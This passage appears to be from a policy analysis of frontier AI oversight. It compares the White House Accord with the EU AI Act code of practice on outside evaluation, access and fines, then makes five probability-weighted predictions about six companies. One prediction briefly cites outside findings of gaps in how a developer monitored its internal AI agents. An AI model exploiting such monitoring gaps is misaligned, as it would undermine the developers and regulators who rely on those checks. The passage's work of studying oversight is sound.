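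A list of forbidden relationships cannot remove that worry as long as the developer chooses the evaluator each time. Long contracts that the developer cannot easily cancel would help, as would having someone else choose the evaluator. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

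The Trump administration has a separate framework for AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### The European code of practice

European rules go further because they are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

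The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did that month, still has to satisfy the Act by other means.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model is released. The developer must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. If a serious cyber security breach involves the model, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

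| | White House Accord | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside assessor | The company | The company, but the Commission can also appoint experts |
| What the assessor may see | No stated minimum | Adequate access for testing; the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code |
| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | The AI Office |
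| What the company must publish | No stated requirement | Summaries, if others need them to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What failure can cost | No penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer may also go ahead without outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified independent evaluators and could not appoint any, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is practical, but it makes a shortage of assessors, which helped stall the Pentagon's certification programme, a valid excuse.

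A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined 3 per cent of it, or $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53. But a large penalty changes behaviour only if companies think they might have to pay it, and few defence contractors had reason to think so.

The Commission may also run into California's problem with wording, because the developer still writes the framework and sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. But the Commission can look beyond the framework's text in a dispute by asking for documents and sending in its own experts, and it can restrict or recall a model.

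### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the cases, and the percentages are rough judgements. All five concern the six companies that signed the Accord.

**1. By 31 January 2027, at least five of the six will have confirmed hiring an outside auditor or evaluator (85 per cent).** Hiring an auditor is cheap for these companies, one team can arrange it, and the White House will notice if it doesn't happen. The same six also met the Seoul deadline or came close. OpenAI already works with four outside organisations and might count one of them. The date is a month after the deadline because companies may be slow to announce the hire. The prediction fails if two or more companies have no auditor confirmed by either the company or the White House.

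A success here would be weak evidence about whether the companies have kept the Accord as a whole. If each of the six companies had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five dated commitments, and all the outcomes were independent, the chance that every company would meet every commitment would be about 4 per cent. Headlines about broken promises are therefore likely even if the companies do most of what they agreed to do.

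**2. At the end of 2027, fewer companies will have a published outside finding on the security of their model weights than on their models' dangerous capabilities (90 per cent).** Strong protection for weights is expensive and slows down the researchers who use them. Anthropic loosened part of its security standard in the month it took effect. Capability tests are easier to arrange, and outsiders such as Irregular and the US government's AI centre already run them. The prediction covers only published findings, so the count could miss a company that protects its weights well in secret.

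**3. Of the first five outside reports published in 2027 that test safeguards at these companies, at least three will describe a serious gap that the company had not disclosed (75 per cent).** Outside checks in Britain and Australia found problems that self-assessments had missed, and METR has already found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The main reason for doubt is that companies choose the evaluator and the scope, and may fix a problem before the report comes out. The prediction is wrong if two or fewer of the five reports describe such a gap, and untested if fewer than five are published that year.

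**4. By the end of 2027, at least one of the companies will relax a safeguard or threshold within three months of a model reaching the level that triggers it (70 per cent).** A rule is most burdensome when it starts to apply. When OpenAI released the first model to which its safeguards against misalignment seemed to apply, it announced that they had an extra condition. It is now rewriting its framework, shortly after rating its Astra model Critical for hacking. The new version could be stricter, since the July attack has made weak rules embarrassing and SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes. The prediction is wrong if a comparison of every public version of the six frameworks, like Zhu's, finds no such change.

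**5. Neither the European Commission nor California will have penalised any of the six under their frontier AI safety rules by the end of 2027 (80 per cent).** California could have used SB 53 when it sued OpenAI, but it relied on older laws. The Commission tends to move slowly. It opened its first investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms, in March 2024 and issued the first fines 13 months later. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, came almost two years after it opened the case. A fine under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would refute the prediction, and so would a penalty under SB 53, including one agreed in a settlement. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would make an early penalty much more likely.
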